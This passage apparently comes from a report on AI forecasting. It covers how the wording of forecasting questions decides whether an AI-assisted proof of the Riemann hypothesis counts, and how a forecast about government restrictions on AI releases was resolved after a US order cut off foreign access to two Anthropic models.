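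A better test will come in 2030 from the sceptics' top crux, which is whether the tournament's superforecasters will put the risk from AI at 5% or more when surveyed again. Their median would have to rise thirteenfold. Most of the sceptics are superforecasters from the tournament, so the survey would measure whether their own side had changed its view.

### When a yes depends on the wording

AI's contribution to the Riemann hypothesis counts under some questions and not under others.

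| What the question requires | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists (monthly panel) | Yes |
| People find the key pieces by prompting AI (2023 crux) | Almost certainly |
| AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof (Metaculus) | No |
| The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its prize | Not yet |

The median forecast on the Metaculus (2024) question was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Only 17 people forecast on this question, and the late date may partly reflect its strict conditions. Because of Alpöge's guidance, his proof will probably never qualify, even if a journal publishes it.

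The Clay prize would take even longer. Techno-Science reports that the institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the money. A forecasting question that used the prize as its test of success could stay open until at least late 2028, while the panel's question has already resolved.

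None of these wordings anticipated a dispute over whether AI solved the problem first. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed a rival 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. If that proof is correct, some people may argue that AI wasn't first. This hardly matters for the panel's question, because OpenAI had already solved Navier–Stokes.

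In May and June 2026, the panel forecast whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster put the chance of such a restriction by 2030 at 50%. Experts put it at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the American government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order didn't count, because the question was about restricting a release and Anthropic had already released both models.

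The distinction matters because the forecasters disagreed partly about timing. Cutting off people who already use a model is arguably more drastic than delaying its launch, and the directive did show that a government would intervene in the AI market. Those who expected an early restriction thought AI was already dangerous enough, and some expected Europe to act first, using powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product and leave its release alone. The directive fits that argument well, so it gave the more cautious forecasters some support even though it made government intervention look more likely.
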